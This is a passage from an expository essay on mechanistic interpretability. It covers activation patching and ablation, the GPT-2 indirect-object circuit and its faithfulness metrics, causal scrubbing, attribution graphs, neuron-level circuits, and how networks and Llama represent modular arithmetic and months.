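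The restriction doesn't fix the relations, but researchers can do so by announcing the algorithm, layer and number of dimensions before they train a map. Otherwise, someone could try every number of dimensions from 1 to 10 on Llama's carry signal and report only the result for 10, which would look like a discovery.

Linear maps also fail to preserve the distinction that matters most for explaining a mechanism, the one between information a network uses and information that is merely present. An invertible map keeps both kinds, but it can combine them in a single new coordinate, as happened with the inert gender neuron and the direction the model actually uses for number.

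The prediction that IIA will be high on new pairs could prove false, but a high IIA is weak evidence because training targeted the same kind of swap. Stronger predictions concern effects that the training didn't target. If a model adds by using a carry variable at some location, deleting that location should damage its addition, unless other parts compensate. Llama's accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points after such a deletion.

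## Circuits and the relations they preserve

Researchers who study circuits routinely delete parts of a network to find out which parts a behaviour needs. They usually first find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that seems to carry out a particular behaviour, and then work out what each component does. Distributed alignment search works in the opposite order, starting with a chosen algorithm and then searching for its location in the network.

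Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, relate this work to a philosophical account on which a mechanism performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. A claim about a circuit therefore involves two maps. The first keeps some of the network's components and drops the rest. It should preserve which components affect which others, and in what order. The second maps the remaining components to the steps of an algorithm, and should also preserve each component's role.

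Preserving the order alone is very easy. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier words to a later one. Every head adds its result to the residual stream, where any later layer can read it, but heads in the same layer cannot affect each other. Suppose an algorithm has three steps in a row, and we assign one head to each. Each head only has to be in a later layer than the one before. There are 220 ways to choose three layers and 12 heads in each, so 220 × 12³ = 380,160 assignments preserve the algorithm's arrows. Researchers have to intervene on the model to narrow these down.

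### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt, as an interchange intervention does. Ablation is meant to delete the component's information, but researchers disagree about what should replace the activation.

Suppose that a component outputs 11 when the first name in a sentence is the right answer and 9 when the second is, and that later layers subtract 10 from their input.

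- Zero ablation outputs 0. The later layers get −10, far from the 1 or −1 that they normally get.
- Mean ablation outputs the average, 10. The later layers get 0, which favours neither name.
- Resample ablation outputs the component's activation on another prompt chosen at random, so 11 or 9 regardless of the right answer.

Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between prompts. They keep the constant 10, which may carry useful information, such as that the answer should be a name. Resampling also has the advantage of using only activations that the component really produces, whereas mean ablation uses 10, which this component never outputs.

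Changing a component's output affects everything downstream. Path patching changes the output only along chosen routes, so it can separate a direct effect from one that passes through other components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study attention heads, and counted an effect as direct if it did not pass through another head, even if it passed through layers of ordinary hidden units (MLP layers). Their circuit therefore preserves "directly affects" only in this looser sense.

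### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, which has become a standard test case for the field. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities, so the difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

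That percentage comes from comparing only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports the model's accuracy as about 80%, probably because it counts an answer as wrong if the model ranks some other word first.

Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

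To find the heads that carry out these steps, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced each head's activation with its activation on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept the heads with a large direct effect on the logit difference. Then they looked for the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

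| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | link the second "John" to the first and record where the first was |
| Induction heads | supply the same information, with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | use this information to turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
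| Negative name mover heads | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

The researchers also checked some of these roles without using the task. When they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The duplicate token heads attended to earlier copies of a word even in random sequences.

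Mapping 26 heads to three steps loses a good deal of detail. No step corresponds to the negative name movers, which work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads stop the model from being too confident. Step 2 also doesn't specify whether the network removes "John" by avoiding the name or by avoiding its position, which are different mechanisms. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position where "John" first appeared, and the name itself matters less. The 26 heads also cannot do the task alone. The researchers left the MLP layers running throughout, and the model failed when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

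### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit *C* in a model *M*. They used *F* for the average logit difference and ran the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it.

**Faithfulness** requires *F*(*C*) to be close to *F*(*M*). The gap was 0.46 and *F*(*M*) was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the two to stay close when we knock out the same heads from both. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit,

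|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. To see why faithfulness isn't enough, imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful explanation. But if we knock out that one, the network still works while the explanation has nothing left.

**Minimality** requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other heads such that removing the head noticeably changes the circuit's performance once *K* has been removed.

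Completeness is the criterion closest to a homomorphism. It treats knocking out a set of components *K* as an operation and requires the circuit and the network to respond to it alike. Faithfulness covers only the case where *K* is empty.

GPT-2 small had backups much like the imagined network's. Knocking out all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added the eight most important of these to the circuit. When they knocked out random sets of heads or whole groups, the enlarged circuit responded much as the model did. But when they searched for sets that would make the two disagree, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%.

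A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but random knockouts easily showed it to be incomplete. So a researcher who chose between the two by faithfulness alone would pick the worse explanation.

Other published circuits also contain parts they may not need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to six circuits and reports that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well those two approximated the model.

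### How the score depends on the method

The figure of 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes to the method. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated heads at every word instead of only outside the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

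A circuit's score even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 for the full model, and 3 and 1.5 for the circuit. Both pairs average 2.25, so dividing the averages gives 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, while Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got substantially higher scores.

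In this example, the circuit scores 100% even though it matches the model on neither prompt. The real circuit has the same problem. Its scores on individual prompts vary widely, and a few are in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation is simply correct. They use tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from written programs, so how they work is known. One of them outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but under resampling it doesn't count, because the positions are replaced with identical ones. An earlier evaluation had compared three automatic search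 methods, all based on resampling, with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and they seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that resampling requires, and had all three methods ablate connections, each method recovered it perfectly.

The claim that a component matters is therefore incomplete without a specified ablation, measure and set of prompts. Each choice of these defines a different relation, and experiments determine which components stand in it, so the claim is not arbitrary. But comparing scores across studies is risky when the relations differ. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

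### Causal scrubbing

A circuit diagram implies that many changes to the network should make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this into a test. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a map that sends each node of the simpler graph to its own node in the network. The map must be a homomorphism, so every arrow in the interpretation has to be a possible route in the network. As the 380,160 assignments show, this is a weak requirement. Most of the content comes from the replacements that the hypothesis allows:

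1. Pick an input at random and start from the output.
2. For each component that the hypothesis treats as important, pick another input on which the matching node of the interpretation has the same value, and use that input to compute the component's activation.
3. For each component that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use its activation on any random input.
4. Work back to the inputs in the same way, then measure how much performance has fallen.

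If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change. For example, if a component only checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3, we can replace its activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.

The toy network that counts how many of two switches are on shows what the test can detect. Here are four hypotheses about its whole hidden layer, with the network's accuracy after scrubbing.

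| What the hidden layer is supposed to store | Inputs we may interchange | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| how many switches are on | 01 and 10 | 100% |
| odd or even | 01 and 10; 00 and 11 | 100% |
| whether any switch is on | 01, 10 and 11 | 67% |
| nothing relevant | all four | 50% |

The test rejects the last two hypotheses but cannot distinguish between the first two. Worse, the table is the same for the toy network that doesn't count, so scrubbing accepts the counting hypothesis for that network too. Because the hypothesis doesn't specify how activations translate into values, the test checks only whether inputs that should be equivalent are interchangeable, not whether the network distinguishes inputs that should differ. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

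More specific hypotheses are easier to refute. Suppose we claim that the first hidden unit depends only on the count, and the second only on whether both switches are on. If so, we can compute each unit from a different input without changing the output, as long as that input matches the original in the property the unit depends on. The network that counts still gets every answer right. The hypothesis fails for the other network when the input is 01. We can take the first unit's activation from 10, which has the same count, and the second's from 01 itself. Both are then 1, so the network outputs 2 instead of 1.

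### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If several circuits pass the same tests, finding one of them is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the circuits that pass in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, and they trained it to report whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, the same task as in the switch examples.

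They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly with the rest of the network removed. In each circuit, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates' values followed from one another as the activations did. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms against the network. Both fitted it with a perfect IIA, in a total of 159 different ways.

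The counting network shows how the number of possible readings can grow. Its first hidden unit has activation 0 when no switch is on, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. If we treat 1 as "true", the unit computes "or", and if we treat 1 as "false", it computes "and". The second hidden unit can only be read as "and". If we read the first as "and" too, we couldn't tell one switch from none, so only one reading of the whole network works. But if we add a second copy of the first unit, three readings work, because we can read either copy, or both, as "or".

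Larger networks allow many more readings. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

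These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, even if the network contains two copies of it. The 85 circuits only had to be faithful, and also requiring completeness would probably exclude many. But some explanations do describe different algorithms, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest does not narrow them to one.

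They discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation fits, since an explanation may be useful without being the only one. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know which steps the network takes. The remedy is to find an intervention for which the surviving explanations predict different results, and run it. The same remedy applies to a diagram with open pairs in a partial structure.

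### Attribution graphs

An attention head or an MLP layer often does many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of such large components may be too coarse. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, instead builds circuits from features. The features come from a second network, trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from the residual stream with only a few features active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts.

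Replacing the MLP layers with the second network gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, because the researchers used only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, the replacement chose a different word on half of them, so it is a doubtful guide to how the original works.

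Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. If an MLP layer outputs 5 and the features add up to 4.2, they add an error node with the constant value 0.8. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier word. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

This exact match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would make any features match. The graph also doesn't explain the error nodes, since no arrows lead into them. The correction is only exact until we change an earlier feature. The original layer might then output 7 while the features add up to 5, but the error node would still add 0.8, for a total of 5.8.

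An attribution graph shows how the active features in the corrected model affect one another on one prompt. The number on each arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by a weight, and the numbers on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The researchers then prune the graph, which cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They label the remaining features and group similar ones.

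In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features for saying that word's first letter to features for saying "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where the heads attend. Because the graph freezes the attention patterns, it preserves what information moves between words but not why it moves.

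So the arrows are exact, but they describe the corrected replacement rather than the original model. To test whether the original works the same way, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in it and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. They report that the effects were generally of the predicted kind, with some deviations. This experiment is much better evidence for the explanation than the exact match is. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) has since made the method available for open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

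### Back to individual neurons

A circuit can consist of heads, features or single hidden units (neurons), and this choice determines the objects of the structure and so which relations the map can preserve. Many researchers gave up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that unrelated concepts share neurons. If so, researchers must first separate the concepts, for example by training a second network to learn features.

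Several groups questioned this in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as features from sparse autoencoders, a common kind of second network, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job.

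One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why that is hard to settle. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that it responds both to a password-cracking program and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output (the program is John the Ripper). The neuron therefore has two functions if we sort neurons by what activates them, but only one if we sort them by what they contribute. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

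A circuit made of neurons needs no replacement model or error nodes, because its objects are already in the network, but it may be very large. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that uses only some of its groups of neurons for each word. They deleted the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups, and the model's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the 92.2% figure excludes a group that is always on, and that including it raises the share of activations kept from about 8% to about 18%.

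inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per word to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read a diagram with 286,000 boxes. One behaviour may need far fewer neurons than prediction in general, but researchers will still have to group them, and each grouping needs a justification.

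Neurons may also be the right units for only part of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream to be compressed in this way even if the neurons are not. Explaining how layers communicate might then require different objects than explaining what each layer computes.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers can sometimes find out whether two networks work in the same way before they know what that way is. In March 2026, Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they use a sample:

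1. Take the first network and alter components outside its circuit. This gives a variant that should still have the same interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the first network's activations into the variant's, and the reverse. Do the same for the first network and the second.
3. Record whether the first network is closer to its own variant or to the second network.
4. Swap the networks' places, and repeat many times.

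The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network. If each is just as likely to be closer to the other network as to its own variants, the score is 1, and the similarity of their activations gives no reason to think they work differently.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for repeats by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution scored high. Different sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against the counting solutions. The score therefore also reflects how different two algorithms are.

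They then compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family on indirect object identification, a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected. If large and small models in a family share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

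The method is promising, but it doesn't avoid the difficulties with circuits. To make the variants, researchers must already know which components are outside the circuit, and the answer depends on which kind of ablation they use. The method also relies on linear maps between activations, so it could miss a similarity that only a non-linear map would reveal.

### How circuits do on the tests of informativeness

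Researchers can specify in advance which relations a circuit should preserve by stating the units, the ablation, the measure and the prompts they will use. If they don't, the indirect object circuit could score either 87% or over 100%, depending on choices that look minor.

Whether a circuit preserves the relevant distinctions depends on the question. The 26-head circuit preserves enough to show that GPT-2 small solves the task by detecting which name occurs twice, but it drops almost everything needed to explain what the MLP layers contribute.

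The best constraints on the map came from experiments that didn't use the task's score. If someone had picked a head only because it improved the circuit's faithfulness, we wouldn't particularly expect it to copy names in general or detect repeated words in random text. Such checks help guard against the thousands of alternatives that Méloux and colleagues found, because an alternative that fits only the outputs would probably fail them.

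The circuit also yielded a new prediction. If the model rejects whichever name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary just before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

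This prediction could have failed, but it depends only on the three-step algorithm, not on which heads carry out the steps, so it supports the algorithm more than the circuit. Predictions about the heads themselves have been less successful. The model kept working without its name mover heads, and even the enlarged circuit failed the hardest knockout tests.

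## Activations that mirror the structure of a task

The maps discussed so far run from a network to an algorithm. A network's activations may also share a structure with something outside it, such as numbers or months, and we can ask whether the shared structure explains what the network does. We start with small networks trained on arithmetic, because there the shared structure is almost exact and mathematicians already had a theory of it.

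### Rotations that add

Addition modulo 12 is the arithmetic of a clock face, with 0 in place of 12. For example, 9 + 5 = 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The numbers 0 to 11 form a group under this addition. A representation of the group sends each number *k* to an invertible matrix ρ(*k*) such that

ρ(*a* + *b*) = ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*).

One representation sends *k* to a rotation of the plane by 30*k* degrees. So 9 becomes a rotation of 270° and 5 becomes a rotation of 150°. Together they rotate the plane by 420°, which has the same effect as 60°, the rotation for 2.

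We can replace 30° with any multiple of 30°, because twelve steps still add up to a whole number of turns.

| Turn for each step | Numbers that produce no rotation | What we can read from the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | all twelve | nothing |
| 30° | 0 | the number |
| 90° | 0, 4, 8 | the remainder after dividing by 4 |
| 120° | 0, 3, 6, 9 | the remainder after dividing by 3 |
| 150° | 0 | the number |
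| 180° | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | odd or even |

The middle column lists the kernel of each representation, the elements it sends to the identity matrix. Two numbers get the same matrix exactly when their difference is in the kernel, so a representation with a larger kernel distinguishes fewer numbers. The 90° representation, for instance, gives 2, 6 and 10 the same matrix. The trivial representation, in the top row, preserves every sum but gives every number the same matrix, much like the constant and zero maps in measurement.

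The 30° and 150° representations both give all twelve numbers distinct positions on the circle, but in a different order. With steps of 150°, the neighbours of 0 are 5 and 7. This map still preserves addition exactly, even though consecutive numbers are no longer next to each other.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that a small transformer trained on modular addition works with rotations like these. On their trigonometric account, the network turns *a* and *b* into sines and cosines, combines them with identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

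cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where θ is the turn for each step. The identities are just the rule for multiplying rotation matrices, written out in coordinates.

For 9 + 5, steps of 30° give the right answer, 2, a score of 1. But the candidates 1 and 3 each score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. With steps of 90°, 2, 6 and 10 tie for first place, and with steps of 120°, 2, 5, 8 and 11 tie. If the network adds the 90° and 120° scores together, 2 gets a total of 2 and no other candidate gets more than 1. So two representations that each fail to distinguish some numbers can together give a clearer answer than one that distinguishes them all. The trivial representation doesn't help, because it gives every candidate a score of 1.

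### Three accounts of the same networks

Later in 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended this account to all finite groups in *A toy model of universality*, where "universality" is the idea that different networks learn the same features and methods. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the proposed algorithm. The network converts the inputs *x* and *y* to matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*xyz*⁻¹). The trace is highest when *z* = *xy*. For a rotation of the plane, the trace is twice the cosine of the angle, so Nanda's scoring rule is a special case.

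These networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on *x* to a number that depends on *y*, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how such units multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues studied networks of the same kind in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. ("Grokking" is when a network starts getting new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples.) One of their groups, *S*₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five places, and the task is to find the single rearrangement equivalent to *y* followed by *x*. Suppose *y* moves place 1 to place 3, and *x* moves place 3 to place 4. Together they move place 1 to place 4. In their account, one unit's *y* number depends only on where *y* moves place 1, and its *x* number depends only on which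 place *x* moves to place 4. The two numbers cancel when those places match, as they do here. The 24 rearrangements that move place 1 to place 3 form a block of the group called a coset, and the unit has the same *y* number for all of them.

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier accounts describe the units correctly but don't explain how the units combine to find the answer. In their own account, the matrices of a representation shuffle a small set of vectors. The main representation for *S*₅ shuffles five vectors just as the rearrangements shuffle the five places. In effect, this lets the network give each place *p* a mark *m*(*p*). The unit for "1 moves to 4" then computes

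max(0, *m*(*p*) − *m*(*q*)),

where *p* is the place that *x* moves to 4 and *q* is the place to which *y* moves 1. If the result is positive, the unit lowers the score of every answer that moves 1 to 4. There are 25 such units, one for each pair of places.

This amounts to a process of elimination. Each candidate answer specifies where each of the five places goes, so five units can lower its score. For the right answer, *p* and *q* are always the same place, so all five units are at zero. For a wrong answer, *p* and *q* each still run through all five places, so the five differences between their marks add up to zero. If the marks are all different, these differences cannot all be zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the wrong answer's score.

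This account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learn another four-dimensional representation of *S*₅ much less often. The smallest suitable set for that representation has 10 vectors rather than 5, so it requires 100 units instead of 25.

### Proofs of accuracy as a test

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The method works like this:

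1. Use the account to build an idealized version of the trained network.
2. Calculate how far the idealized network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must get all of these right.

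A wrong account can only lower the guaranteed accuracy, because the third step compares the idealized network with the real one. A good account also saves time. The group's symmetry makes the lead the same for every input in Wu and colleagues' idealized network, so running that network once is enough to find the lead.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on *S*₅. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were always right. Proofs based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account either.

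Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with no guarantee and found that many did not fit their account. In some, the marks varied from unit to unit, and in others some of the 25 pairs were missing. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so those properties are real but compatible with more than one way of computing the answer.

A high guarantee is strong evidence for an account, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against it, because whoever turns the informal account into a proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have done this for cosets. Interventions, in this case, were weak evidence for an account. Stander and colleagues had used several to support their coset account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not work by cosets, the results again favored cosets.

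More recent work addresses why training finds representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that networks learn them on this kind of task.

### How Llama adds months

Language models place weekdays and months on circles in their activations, in calendar order. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by numbering the months, adding 6 + 8 = 14 as it would in any other sum, and then converting 14 to February. It does not turn halfway round the month circle, as the circular layout might suggest.

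The model answers 82% of such questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours, as long as the number to add is no larger than the cycle. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. They could swap in a different starting month with almost perfect success just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Just after that block, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points and swaps of the answer began to work instead, so the model had evidently combined the inputs there. But they could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays at that point in the prompt until layers 22–25.

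They then swapped activations between tasks. When they copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14. Across all the months questions, this second kind of swap never produced a month, and more than 60% of the time it produced either the predicted number or a number exactly 100 larger, such as 114.

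Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, so a representation of addition modulo 12 would have to be the same for both. But after a swap they led to different numbers, so the activations at layer 18 mirror ordinary addition instead.

They do so with several circles at once. Feucht and colleagues found circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. Each circle represents ordinary addition with a different kernel. On the circle with period 10, for example, the kernel is the multiples of 10, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle, which fits the strange answers of 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that adding months never requires the model to represent the hundreds, because the sums are small.

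Most of the layer's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. This is much stronger evidence than there was for the carry variable in the same model, where deleting the variable's supposed location made almost no difference.

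Distributed alignment search can produce parasite features, so the first experiment alone is not conclusive. The later results are harder to explain this way because nobody had trained the maps to make swaps work between tasks. However, to change the answer by moving activations around the circles, the researchers had to make the signal ten times as strong as usual, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else. They also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

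### Steering along a curve

The circle of months does appear eventually, so it may matter later in the computation. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the same model at layer 28. For each answer, they averaged the activations over the prompts with that answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. Weekdays and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves.

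They then moved the model's activations from one answer to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, not close to any day. In the experiments, following the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

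| Task | Match between distances: curve | Match between distances: straight line | Unnatural output: curve | Unnatural output: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The "match" columns give the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the curve of outputs. The "unnatural output" columns measure how much the outputs differ from those the model gives without interference, so lower is better.

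Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would move the outputs smoothly from one answer to another. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was. The fit was fairly good for weekdays, months and letters (*R*² between 0.75 and 0.78) but weaker for ages (0.47).

These experiments show that the curve affects what the model outputs, but not that the model finds its answer by moving along the curve. The researchers grouped both activations and outputs by the right answer, and they took the activations from a layer well after the one where the model adds. We would therefore expect activations close to the average for Friday to make "Friday" likely. The orderly path between the averages is a more substantial finding, but it concerns how the model expresses an answer it has already computed.

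### Whether the system uses the relation

Philosophers of mind have a similar worry about brains. A "structural representation" is supposed to work like a map, in that relations among internal states correspond to relations among things in the world and the system makes use of this correspondence. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* shows that the account depends heavily on what "makes use of" means.

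One of Artiga's examples is a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when a bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. Suppose it fires 50 times as fast when it is on. We get a homomorphism by matching "fires 50 times as fast" with "has 20,000 times the frequency", which is the relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise. But if the cell fired 100 times as fast instead, the cricket would escape just as often, because it uses the two states and not the relation between them.

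Artiga therefore recommends a test that weakens the correspondence between the relations while leaving each state matched to its own object. If the system then does worse, that is evidence that it was using the relation. Artiga notes that several philosophers have called neural networks homomorphic to what they represent, but that someone still has to show that the networks depend on the homomorphism in this way.

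Arithmetic illustrates what the test requires. A network could store all 144 sums modulo 12 as a list, with number codes that happen to lie on a circle. If we shuffled the codes and relabelled the list to match, the network would work as well as before. The same shuffle would break a network that adds by rotation, because combining two turns would no longer give the right sum, even though each code would still identify its number.

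Llama's neurons offer some evidence of this kind. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. We would expect this if the model used the circle with period 2. The experiment isn't quite Artiga's test, because removing the neurons also removes information about the individual sums.

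On Nicholas Shea's view, as Artiga reports it, some component must also be sensitive to the relation between the states. About 17 of the 28 Llama neurons process the two numbers separately and multiply the results. One responds when the hour is a multiple of 5 and the number added to it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. These neurons are certainly sensitive to both numbers together.

Even so, this may not be structural representation in Shea's sense. In a 2023 paper on organized representations, Shea points out that when similar states represent similar things, a system can use that arrangement to compute, for example to add, without any relation between the states representing anything. Llama's addition seems to work this way. It needs the numbers to be in the right places on the circles, but the distance between 6 and 8 does not have to represent anything. The arrangement matters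 for explaining behaviour because later operations depend on it, whether or not we call it structural representation.

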